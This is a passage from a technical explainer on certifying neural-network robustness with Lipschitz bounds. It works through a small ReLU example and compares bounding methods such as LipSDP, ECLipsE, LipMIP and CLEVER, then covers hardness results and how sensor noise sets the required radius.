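Constraints on the input can also increase the certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that the maximum needs to cover only the part of the ball that satisfies them. If x₁ is a physical quantity that cannot be negative, no valid input lies in the steepest wedge of g, so the global constant falls from 2 to 1.5 and the certified radius rises from 0.1 to 0.133.

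### When the steepest slope does not persist

A larger tolerance makes the example harder. With δ = 1 the true radius is 2, because D(ε) = 0.5ε at every distance. The local certificate now needs a ball large enough to cross creases:

| Radius of the ball, R | L(R) | δ/L(R) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| above 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

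The best certified radius is 2/3, a third of the true one, even though every constant in the table is exact. The bound δ/L(R) equals the true radius only if the output can keep rising or keep falling at the steepest rate all the way from x₀, which is impossible in g. For example, suppose both inputs decrease equally from (1, 0). The output falls to −0.25 at (0.5, −0.5), where neuron P switches off. It then rises three times as fast and is back at 0 by (1/3, −2/3), so the steep part cancels the earlier change instead of adding to it. A Lipschitz constant gives the size of the steepest gradient but not its direction, so the bound is computed as if the two changes added up.

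*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids some of this loss by using the smaller constants that hold closer to x₀. A path from x₀ passes through small balls before it reaches large ones, and at distance t the slope is at most L(t). The total change within R is therefore at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R. For g, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 up to a distance of 0.5, plus 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from there to a distance of 1. The total reaches the tolerance of 1 at that distance, so the certified radius rises from 2/3 to 1. In practice, *RecurJac* replaces the integral with a sum over 30 intervals and uses the constant at the outer end of each, which keeps the bound valid.

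Another improvement is to compare every input only with x₀. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define the anchored Lipschitz constant as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x₀)|/‖x − x₀‖ over all x. The ordinary constant compares every pair of points, so a steep stretch far from x₀ makes it large even if the outputs there are close to f(x₀). For g at (1, 0), the anchored constant is 0.5 over the whole plane, which gives the exact radius of 2. The anchored constant is harder to compute, because the largest gradient in a region gives the ordinary constant but there is no such shortcut for the anchored one. The gradient at x₀ gives only a lower bound.

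The loss can also grow with the number of inputs. For example, a network might output the ReLU of the smallest of 100 sensor readings, all of which are 0 at the reference input x₀. Raising the output by δ requires every reading to rise by δ, which is an ℓ2 distance of 10δ. But wherever one reading is positive and smaller than the rest, the output equals that reading, so its slope is 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 in every ball around x₀, and the certified radius is δ, a tenth of the true radius. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) describes a similar loss for classifiers at corners of the decision boundary, where it can reach a factor of √d if d half-spaces meet. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sensor example has no loss because the true radius is also δ.

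### Changing the norm or the units

Many methods compute L for the ℓ2 norm, which Xu and Sivaranjani describe as standard in signal processing and control. If the application needs an ℓ∞ radius, an ℓ2 radius of r can be converted, but with n inputs it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n, because the corners of the ℓ∞ box must also fit inside the ℓ2 ball. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of r, since the ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ box of the same radius.

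The radius of g at tolerance 0.2 is 0.4 in both norms. Converting the ℓ2 result to ℓ∞ gives 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28, which loses 29% of the radius. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) gives an example with 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a small colour image, where a certified radius of 4 in the ℓ1 norm becomes about 0.072 in the ℓ2 norm. It is better to compute L in the norm used in the application, which for ℓ∞ errors means using the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

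The input errors that a certified radius allows also depend on how the inputs are scaled. In the drone controller that Kessler and colleagues studied, the pitch angle ranged from −0.93 to −0.07 and the horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.7. An error of 0.1 is about 12% of the first range and 0.2% of the second. If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 0.05 allows an error of about 0.04 in the angle and 2.1 in the position. One of their verification tools did not support normalisation, so they added the rescaling to the network as extra layers.

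Rescaling by range still treats an error of 5% as equally likely in every input. An alternative is to divide each error vᵢ by nᵢ, the largest error expected from that sensor. The norm is then max |vᵢ|/nᵢ, and its dual is Σ nᵢ|cᵢ| for a gradient c. A radius of 1 in this norm covers exactly the errors within these limits. The Lipschitz argument works for any norm, and *ANCER* (2021) uses this to certify classifiers over regions that extend further in some directions than in others.

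Suppose x₁ in the example can be wrong by up to 0.6 and x₂ by up to 0.2, and the tolerance is again 0.2. The ordinary ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is too small to cover an error of 0.6. But both neurons stay active throughout the box of possible errors, where the gradient is (0, 0.5). The weighted constant is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the output changes by at most 0.1, which is within the tolerance. The ordinary radius is small only because the output is sensitive to x₂, which has the more accurate sensor.

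### Lipschitz robustness and tolerance robustness

Tolerance robustness is the requirement behind the robustness radius, that the output stays within δ throughout the ball. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call it standard robustness and distinguish it from Lipschitz robustness, which limits the change in proportion to the distance:

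|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ for every x within ε of x₀.

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies tolerance robustness with δ = L·ε, because every input in the ball is within ε of its centre. The converse is false. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.1 within a distance of 0.001 and then stays constant. The network meets a tolerance of 0.2 at every ε, but it is Lipschitz robust only if L is at least 100.

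Lipschitz robustness is still a weaker condition than a local Lipschitz constant of the same size, because it compares each input only with x₀, while the local constant compares all pairs of inputs in the ball. For g at (1, 0), L = 0.5 is enough for Lipschitz robustness at any ε, but the local Lipschitz constant reaches 2. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more extreme example, a function that equals x at rational numbers and 0 at irrational ones. This function is Lipschitz robust at 0 with L = 1, but it is discontinuous at every other point.

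The stronger properties are also harder to prove. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues) notes that the pairwise property compares two runs of the network, whereas tolerance robustness compares one run with a fixed reference output. Methods for proving single-run properties are more mature.

Casadio and colleagues tested the difference on small image classifiers with 100 ReLU neurons. They trained networks for each property and then used a verifier to find the share of test images at which each property held:

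| Training | Tolerance robustness, clothing images | Tolerance robustness, traffic signs | Lipschitz robustness, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| For tolerance robustness | 65.8% | 24% | 0% |
| For Lipschitz robustness | 100% | 97% | 0% |

Training for the stronger property thus made the weaker one much easier to prove. The zeros in the last column depend on the chosen L, since every ReLU network is Lipschitz robust if L is large enough.

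Kessler and colleagues also trained their regression controller for Lipschitz robustness but verified a weaker property, partly because they could not include the input distance in the formula they gave the verifier. Their property limits the change in output to L/ε, whereas Lipschitz robustness would limit it to at most L·ε. With L and ε both equal to 0.001, the verified limit is 1 instead of one millionth, so passing at that setting shows almost nothing about how steep the controller is.

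An engineer with one fixed tolerance needs only tolerance robustness, and may reject a network that is good enough by also demanding a small L. The proportional bound is worth the extra effort if the tolerance may change later, because a single L certifies a radius of δ/L for every tolerance δ, up to the size of the ball. The bound also guarantees that very small errors have very small effects.

### When curvature gives a better bound

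A Lipschitz certificate ignores the gradient at x₀, although software can compute it exactly and cheaply. Curvature certificates start from this gradient and limit how quickly it can change. Let s be the dual norm of the gradient at x₀, and let K be a number such that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. At distance t from x₀, the slope is then at most s + K·t. Adding this up from 0 to ε gives

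D(ε) ≤ s·ε + K·ε²/2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the certified radius

(√(s² + 2Kδ) − s)/K.

Entesari and colleagues derive this formula for classifiers, with the margin in place of δ. An earlier method, in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), requires numerical optimisation to find the radius but can give the exact ℓ2 radius under some conditions.

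Entesari and colleagues also prove when the curvature radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz one. For regression, their condition simplifies to

K ≤ 2L(L − s)/δ.

A curvature bound therefore helps most when the network is much flatter at x₀ than at its steepest point and the tolerance is small. If x₀ is at the steepest point, then s = L and the right-hand side is zero, so the bound cannot improve on δ/L.

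The gain can be large, as with tanh at x₀ = 2, where the slope is about 0.07 but the global Lipschitz constant is 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the global constant certifies a radius of 0.05, and the anchored constant of about 0.58 raises this to 0.086. The curvature constant of about 0.77 gives a certified radius of 0.28, compared with a true radius of about 0.45.

ReLU networks cannot use this method directly. Their gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet, even between inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so no finite K exists. For a deep network with smooth activations, K has to be bounded from above using the curvature and Lipschitz constants of all the layers. If that bound is too loose, the condition above fails and δ/L is the better certificate.

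## Computing Lipschitz bounds for a trained network

Listing the gradients of four activation patterns was enough to find the Lipschitz constant of the example network g. A network with 100 ReLU neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so most methods compute an upper bound on the constant without listing them. The fastest of these takes less than a millisecond on a small network, while exact methods can take exponential time.

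### Multiplying the layer norms

The simplest upper bound on the global constant is the product of the layer norms, which was 4 for g in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, a weight matrix's norm is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. If the steepest slope of the activation function is not 1, the product also includes that slope once for each hidden layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the trivial bound. The bound works for networks of any depth and does not depend on the biases.

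The method uses the size of each layer's largest stretch but not its direction. In the ℓ2 norm, the first layer of g has norm 1.78 and the last layer has norm 1.41, so the product is 2.52. The first layer stretches most along the direction (0.79, 0.62). If both neurons are active, a step of length 1 in that direction raises P by 1.40 and Q by 1.10. The last layer subtracts Q from P, so the output changes by only 0.31. The exact global ℓ2 constant of g is 1.41, the norm of the gradient (1, 1) in one of the wedges.

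The looseness of the product bound compounds with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani measured it on random ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer. With 5 layers, the product was 6 times as large as the best global bound in their comparison, and with 25 layers it was more than 11,000 times as large.

### Turning slope limits into a matrix inequality

LipSDP gave the best global bounds in that comparison. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. It handles all layers together, so it can account for some of the cancellation between them.

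The method compares two arbitrary inputs. For one neuron, let Δv be the difference between the two numbers that enter it, and Δz the difference between its two outputs. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so Δz has the same sign as Δv and is no larger. One quadratic inequality expresses both facts:

Δz·(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

Other activation functions have similar inequalities. If the slope lies between α and β, then (Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0. LipSDP combines these inequalities as follows:

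1. Write one inequality for each neuron.
2. Multiply each inequality by a weight of zero or more, and add them up. The sum S cannot be negative.
3. Find weights and the smallest number ρ for which ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ S, where Δx and Δf are the differences in input and output. This must hold for all values of Δx and Δz, including combinations that no pair of inputs can produce.
4. Since S ≥ 0, it follows that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

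Both sides in step 3 are quadratic in the differences, so the condition is that a certain symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic expression is never negative. The entries of the matrix depend linearly on ρ and the weights. Minimising ρ under this condition is therefore a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its global minimum.

For g, the calculation fits on one line. Let a and b be the differences in x₁ and x₂, and p and q the differences in the outputs of P and Q. With weights of 2 and 8/3, and ρ = 2,

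2(a² + b²) − (p − q)² − 2p(a + b − p) − (8/3)q(a + 0.5b − q) = 2(a − p/2 − 2q/3)² + 2(b − p/2 − q/3)² + (5/9)q².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The last two terms subtracted on the left are also never negative, by the slope inequalities for P and Q. Therefore (p − q)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), and the bound is √2 ≈ 1.41. This is the exact global constant, whereas the product is 78% too large.

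LipSDP is not exact in general, because step 3 also covers combinations of Δx and Δz that cannot occur. Extra constraints can exclude some of them. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) adds inequalities that ReLU satisfies and lowers the bound for a small two-layer network from 1.2528 to 1.1817.

### A flaw in one version of LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed versions with different numbers of weights. The version that takes the least computation uses one weight per layer, and a more accurate one uses one per neuron. The version that takes the most computation also has a weight for each pair of neurons, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons.

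The version with pairs is invalid because it falsely assumes that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 while another's rises from −2 to 0. Their outputs rise by 1 and 0, respectively. The first input rises by 1 less than the second, but the first output rises by 1 more, so the slope for the pair is −1, which is not between 0 and 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one weight per neuron to avoid published counterexamples to the version with pairs.

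Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with pairs gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This closeness is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed, because an invalid constraint can make the computed value smaller than the true constant.

### Why LipSDP becomes expensive

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it grows with both width and depth. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the version with one weight per neuron took 28 seconds for 10 layers of 60 neurons and 417 seconds for 25 layers. They describe the growth with depth as exponential, but these two times suggest growth closer to the cube of the depth, since 2.5 times as many layers took about 15 times as long. Even at that rate, the method soon becomes impractical as networks get deeper.

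A common remedy is to split a deep network into shorter ones, bound each separately and multiply the results. The multiplication brings back part of the looseness of the product of layer norms. For a network with 70 layers of 60 neurons, splitting it into groups of 10 layers gave a bound of 1,760, while GLipSDP handled all 70 layers together and gave 201. GLipSDP is a related program that matched LipSDP on every small network in the tests, but it ran out of time on most of the wider networks.

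LipSDP also works in the ℓ2 norm, so for an ℓ∞ radius with n inputs, its bound has to be multiplied by √n. For g, this gives the exact ℓ∞ constant, √2·√2 = 2, because both entries of the steepest gradient are equal. If the output depends on only one of 784 inputs, however, the conversion makes the bound 28 times too large.

### Solving one small problem per layer

Each layer of a feed-forward network receives numbers only from the layer before it. In the LipSDP matrix with one weight per neuron, the nonzero blocks therefore lie on the diagonal or right next to it. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) use this structure in *ECLipsE* to replace the large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones. For ReLU, the method works like this:

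1. Start with M₀ = I, the identity matrix.
2. At hidden layer i, choose a diagonal matrix of weights Λᵢ and compute Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ. The weights must keep Mᵢ positive definite.
3. After the last hidden layer, multiply out WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output layer's weight matrix and M is the latest Mᵢ. The square root of the largest eigenvalue is the bound.

ECLipsE chooses the weights in step 2 with a small semidefinite program that also uses the next layer's weight matrix. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same weight for every neuron in a layer and calculates it from a formula, so it needs no solver. ECLipsE stores only a fixed number of matrices at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth (*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, 2026).

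Splitting the matrix condition into small ones loses nothing. The loss comes from fixing the weights one layer at a time, since the best choice for the next layer may not be the best for the whole network. g has only one hidden layer, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP, 1.41, while ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.80. The differences are larger in a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 neurons:

| Method | Bound on L | Time |
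|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 5,187 | negligible |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50.8 | 0.03 s |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 10.9 | 32 s |
| ECLipsE | 10.6 | 23 s |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 3.2 | 51 s |

ECLipsE-Fast takes a fraction of a second to compute a bound about 100 times smaller than the product bound, so there is little reason to use the product bound for a deep network of this kind.

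### Using the input region to narrow the slopes

All these bounds are global. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in October 2025, bounds the local constant L(R) for an ℓ2 ball around the reference input. It adds three steps at each layer:

1. For each neuron, bound the Lipschitz constant of the number that enters it, using the matrix from the previous layer.
2. Run the network at x₀ to find the value of that number at the centre of the ball. Over the whole ball, it can differ from this value by at most R times the bound from step 1.
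3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over this range, and use them in the layer's matrix condition. For a ReLU neuron, both slopes are 1 if the range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. Otherwise they are 0 and 1.

If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is linear throughout the ball, and the program merges it with the next one. This happens in g. At (1, 0) the number entering each neuron is 1, and for R = 0.5 the ranges are 0.29 to 1.71 for P and 0.44 to 1.56 for Q. Both neurons stay active, so the two layers merge into one with weights (0, 0.5), and the cancellation of x₁ becomes visible. With a tolerance of 0.2, the certified ℓ2 radii of g are:

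| Method | Bound on L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2.52 | 0.079 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.80 | 0.111 |
| LipSDP or ECLipsE | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, R = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last value is the true radius.

The bound is valid only if the slope limits used to compute it are valid. Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula for tanh omits one case. For the range from −1 to 1, it gives a largest slope of 0.42, but tanh has a slope of 1 at zero. Their general definition of the limits is correct, so a program should use that instead.

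The method has three variants. Acc uses one weight per neuron, Fast uses one per layer, and CF replaces the solver with a formula. One test shows how the Acc bound depends on the ball. The network was random, with 5 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. The product of its layer norms was 67, and the norm of its derivatives at the centre was 0.235. For a tolerance of 0.2, the published bounds give these certified radii:

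| Radius of the ball, R | Bound on L(R) | δ/bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.211 | 0.04 |
| 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.658 | 0.008 |

The best result, 0.124, is about 40 times the radius of 0.003 that the product certifies.

### How ECLipsE-Gen-Local performed in tests

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the variants with other methods on 20 small and 20 large random networks. The small networks had 5 to 25 layers with 10 to 60 neurons each, and the large ones had 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons each. All had five inputs and two outputs, and the ball had a radius of 1. Each method had a time limit of 10 minutes for a small network and an hour for a large one.

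On the large networks, the Acc results fell into two groups. In 12 networks the bound was below 0.01, which suggests that the output is almost flat throughout the ball. In the other eight it lay between 55 and 37,259. The largest network, with 70 layers of 120 neurons, was in the second group:

| Method | Bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | negligible |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 0.6 s |
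| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 3.4 s |
| ECLipsE | 67,676 | 771 s |
| LipSDP, split, one weight per neuron | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | 4,764 | 1,431 s |

Even the lowest bound certifies a radius of only 0.00004 for a tolerance of 0.2, so a method can finish on a network of this size without producing a useful certificate. Random weights may also behave differently from trained ones.

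Xu and Sivaranjani tested the Fast variant on a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on large derivatives. For each of 20 images, they ran the variant with eight ball sizes from 1/2 to 1/256 and kept the largest certified radius. The mean radius was 0.0122, 6.14 times the mean from the product of layer norms.

Much of this gain does not depend on the input region. In the largest ball, the bound was already 60 for every image, compared with 236 for the product, which is a factor of 3.9. Smaller balls contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6. A finer choice of ball sizes would probably have helped a little more, because the certified radius equaled the radius of the ball for 8 of the 20 images.

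The certified radii are still small. Their mean of 0.0122 corresponds to changing a single pixel by about 3 of its 255 grey levels. Gradient attacks with an ℓ2 size of 0.5, about 40 times the mean radius, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images. This suggests that most of the true radii are much larger than the certified ones.

### Exact computation with integer variables

Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant of a ReLU network exactly with a method called LipMIP. It uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The main steps are:

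1. Bound the number that enters each neuron over the chosen region.
2. Give each neuron a variable that is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. For a stable neuron, step 1 fixes this value.
3. Write the network's calculation as linear constraints, so that the variables can only form patterns that some input in the region produces.
4. Write the gradient's calculation in the same way. It starts from the output weights and works backwards, multiplying by each neuron's variable and then by the layer's weights. Four linear inequalities can express the product of a bounded number and a 0-or-1 variable.
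5. Maximise the dual norm of the gradient.

Many exact verifiers already use constraints like those in step 3. LipMIP adds the backward calculation.

For g, the gradient is A(1, 1) − B(1, 0.5), where A and B are the variables for P and Q. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.9, P and Q can each be inactive, but no input makes P active while Q is inactive. Step 3 excludes that pattern, so the maximum is 1.5 instead of 2.

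LipMIP computes the exact Lipschitz constant for perturbations in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It requires a technical condition on how the network's creases intersect, which almost every ReLU network meets. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. LipLP is a faster but looser version that lets the 0-or-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1.

Because these values are exact, they can be used to measure the error of other methods. Jordan and Dimakis did this for two kinds of network. The first distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. They compared the methods on it over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second used synthetic data and had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons. For this one, the comparison covered the whole unit cube.

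| Method | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

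No upper bound was best on both the small balls around digits and the whole cube. LipLP and FastLip, which use the input region, did well on the balls but poorly on the cube. The LipSDP figures are less informative because the test used the invalid version with pairs of neurons and multiplied its ℓ2 result by √n.

LipMIP's running time also varied widely. On the digit networks, the standard deviation of 70 seconds was as large as the mean. These networks had only 60 hidden neurons, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

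### Why no fast method can always be accurate

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the constant is hard for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. If 3SAT takes exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of d¹⁻ᶜ for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description.

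*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a stronger result, that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. The proof uses the fact that deciding whether a network's output f is ever positive is NP-hard. If f is never positive, ReLU(f) is zero everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. If f is positive at some inputs but not at others, the constant is greater than 0. An estimate within any fixed factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would determine whether f is ever positive.

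*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant is hard even for networks with a single input. The proof converts a logical formula with two literals per clause into a deep network with a separate input interval for each truth assignment. The slope on each interval is proportional to the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. The steepest slope is therefore proportional to the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, which is NP-hard to determine even to within about 5%.

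These results mean that, unless P = NP, any fast method that always returns a valid upper bound must be very loose on some networks, but they don't rule out good bounds for particular networks.

### Enclosing the gradient in intervals

Interval methods first compute a range for the input to each neuron. The neuron's slope is 1 if that range is positive, 0 if it is negative, and anywhere from 0 to 1 if it includes both positive and negative values. The methods then work backwards through the layers to compute a range for each entry of the gradient. The largest norm that these ranges allow is an upper bound on L(R). FastLip took only about a millisecond in the comparison because it uses this approach.

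Interval bounds can be loose because they treat related quantities as independent. For g in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.9, both neurons can switch off, so the method also allows P to be active while Q is inactive, and it returns 2 instead of the exact 1.5. Cutting the ball into boxes small enough that none crosses both creases lowers the largest bound over the boxes to 1.5. But with 20 inputs, splitting the range of each in two already makes more than a million boxes.

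Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) developed a method in this family for regression networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how a sequence of approximations, such as shrinking intervals, converges to an exact answer. They prove that their method always encloses the true local constant, and that its bounds can get as close to that constant as desired for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks that meet the same condition as in LipMIP. The program rounds every interval outwards, so the enclosure holds despite rounding errors. LipMIP lacks this protection because it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

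Zhou and colleagues say that the method does not scale. They see validated methods mainly as a source of correct answers for checking faster methods.

### Why sampled estimates are not certificates

The largest gradient norm at random points in the ball is only a lower bound on L(R), because the points can miss the steepest region. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.1 around (1, 0), the steepest wedge of g fills about a thousandth of the area. A test with 1,000 random points misses this wedge 36% of the time, and in those cases it returns at most 1.5, although the true constant is 2.

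CLEVER, the robustness score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, is designed to correct for this. It draws many batches of points and records the largest gradient norm in each. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which models maxima that have an upper limit, to these norms and uses the estimated limit in place of L(R). In the comparison above, it used 500 batches of 1,024 points.

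The correction can leave the estimate too low or too high. On the digit networks, CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low, so δ divided by it would be 59% larger than the radius that the true constant certifies. On the synthetic networks, it was 28% too high. An overestimate is harmless for safety, but CLEVER's output doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues consider underestimates more serious because they make a network appear more robust than it is.

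On the digit networks, CLEVER took 20.6 seconds to estimate the Lipschitz constant by sampling. LipLP took 0.23 seconds to compute a valid upper bound, which was about as far from the true constant as CLEVER's estimate.

Sampled gradients are still useful for checking how tight a certified bound is. If the largest sampled norm is 1.4 and the certified bound is 1.5, the true constant lies between them, and a better method could lower the bound by at most 0.1. If the certified bound is 150 instead, a method that needs more computation may be worth trying.

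### Guarantees and network sizes

In this table, the sizes are the largest in the tests described above, so they are not strict limits.

| Method | Guarantee | Local or global | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | Global | 70 layers of 120 neurons (2025) |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | Upper bound, ℓ2 | Global | 25 layers of 60 neurons whole, 70 layers of 120 when split (2025) |
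| ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast | Upper bound, ℓ2 | Global | 70 layers of 120 neurons (2025) |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound, ℓ2 | Local | 70 layers of 120 neurons (2025) |
| FastLip and LipLP | Upper bound | Local | 784 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons (2020) |
| LipMIP | Exact, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | Local | 784 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons (2020) |
| Domain-theoretic method | Upper bound that includes rounding errors | Local | Does not scale, according to its developers (2022) |
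| CLEVER | None | Local | 784 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons (2020) |

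## How operational noise sets the radius a system needs

Operational noise is the error that sensors, transmission and preprocessing add to inputs in normal use. It determines the required radius, η. A network meets the requirement at a given input if its robustness radius r there is at least η. For example, a certified radius of 0.05 is enough for a system whose input errors never exceed 0.01, but too small for one whose sensors are accurate only to 0.15.

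### Input errors set the radius, output errors the tolerance

In operation, the network receives a measured input x̂ instead of the true input x*. Suppose the two are never more than η apart, and the radius at x̂ is at least η. Then

|f(x̂) − f(x*)| ≤ δ.

With x̂ as the reference input, the true input x* lies somewhere in the ball of radius η around x̂. No input in that ball changes the output by more than δ, so the exact position of x* doesn't need to be known. A radius of at least η at x* would work equally well, but only x̂ is available in operation.

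Errors from successive stages add up. If a sensor reading can be off by as much as 0.1 and rounding during transmission can change it by as much as another 0.05, then η is 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Errors in measured outputs reduce the tolerance instead. In the earlier example, an acceptable total error of 0.5 and a model error of 0.3 left δ = 0.2. Engineers usually estimate the model's error by comparing its predictions with measured outputs, such as strain gauge readings. If those measurements can be wrong by 0.05, the model's true error may be as high as 0.35, which leaves δ = 0.15. For the example network g at (1, 0), where D(ε) = 0.5ε, this would reduce the radius from 0.4 to 0.3.

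If the test inputs came from the same noisy sensors, the estimated model error already includes some of the effect of input noise. Subtracting that error in full counts this effect twice and makes the tolerance stricter than it needs to be, which is safe but may reject a good network.

### Sensors with a fixed error limit

Suppose g receives the reading (1, 0), the tolerance is 0.2 and each sensor is accurate to ±0.15. The required radius is then 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm. The local Lipschitz certificate of 0.4 is large enough. The certificates from the product of layer norms (0.05) and the exact global constant (0.1) are too small, even though errors of 0.15 can move the output by at most 0.075, which is within the tolerance. An engineer with only the global constant would have to buy sensors accurate to ±0.1 or compute a better bound, and computing the bound would probably cost less.

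A figure of "±0.15" on a sensor's data sheet may be a strict limit, or it may be two standard deviations of a normal distribution, a range that contains about 95% of errors. If two independent sensors are specified in the second way, at least one error exceeds 0.15 in about 9% of readings, and a certified radius of exactly 0.15 would not cover those readings.

### Gaussian noise has no largest error

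Gaussian noise follows a normal distribution, so arbitrarily large errors are possible and no finite radius covers all of them. The engineer has to choose how often the noise may leave the ball. For n independent inputs with standard deviation σ, the chance that at least one error exceeds η is

1 − (2Φ(η/σ) − 1)ⁿ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the true input of g is (1, 0) and σ = 0.1 for both sensors. The three certificates then give very different guarantees:

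| Certified radius | Chance that the noise leaves the ball |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.013% |

Each percentage is an upper bound on the chance that the output leaves the tolerance. Even the last one is twice the true value. Near (1, 0) the output is 0.5x₂, so only an error of more than 0.4 in x₂ breaks the requirement, and the chance of that is about 0.006%. The bound also counts large errors in x₁, which leave the ball but do not break the requirement.

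### With many inputs, noise rarely finds the worst direction

The gap can be much larger with more inputs. Consider a linear network with 216 inputs and a gradient of ℓ2 length 1. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the squared length of the noise averages 216σ², so the length is close to √216·σ ≈ 14.7σ and almost always between 12.5σ and 17σ.

The output change is the weighted sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, where c is the gradient and v the noise. Its variance is σ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²) = σ², so the noise typically moves the output by only about σ. To move it by 14.7σ, all 216 errors would have to line up with the gradient, but independent errors mostly cancel.

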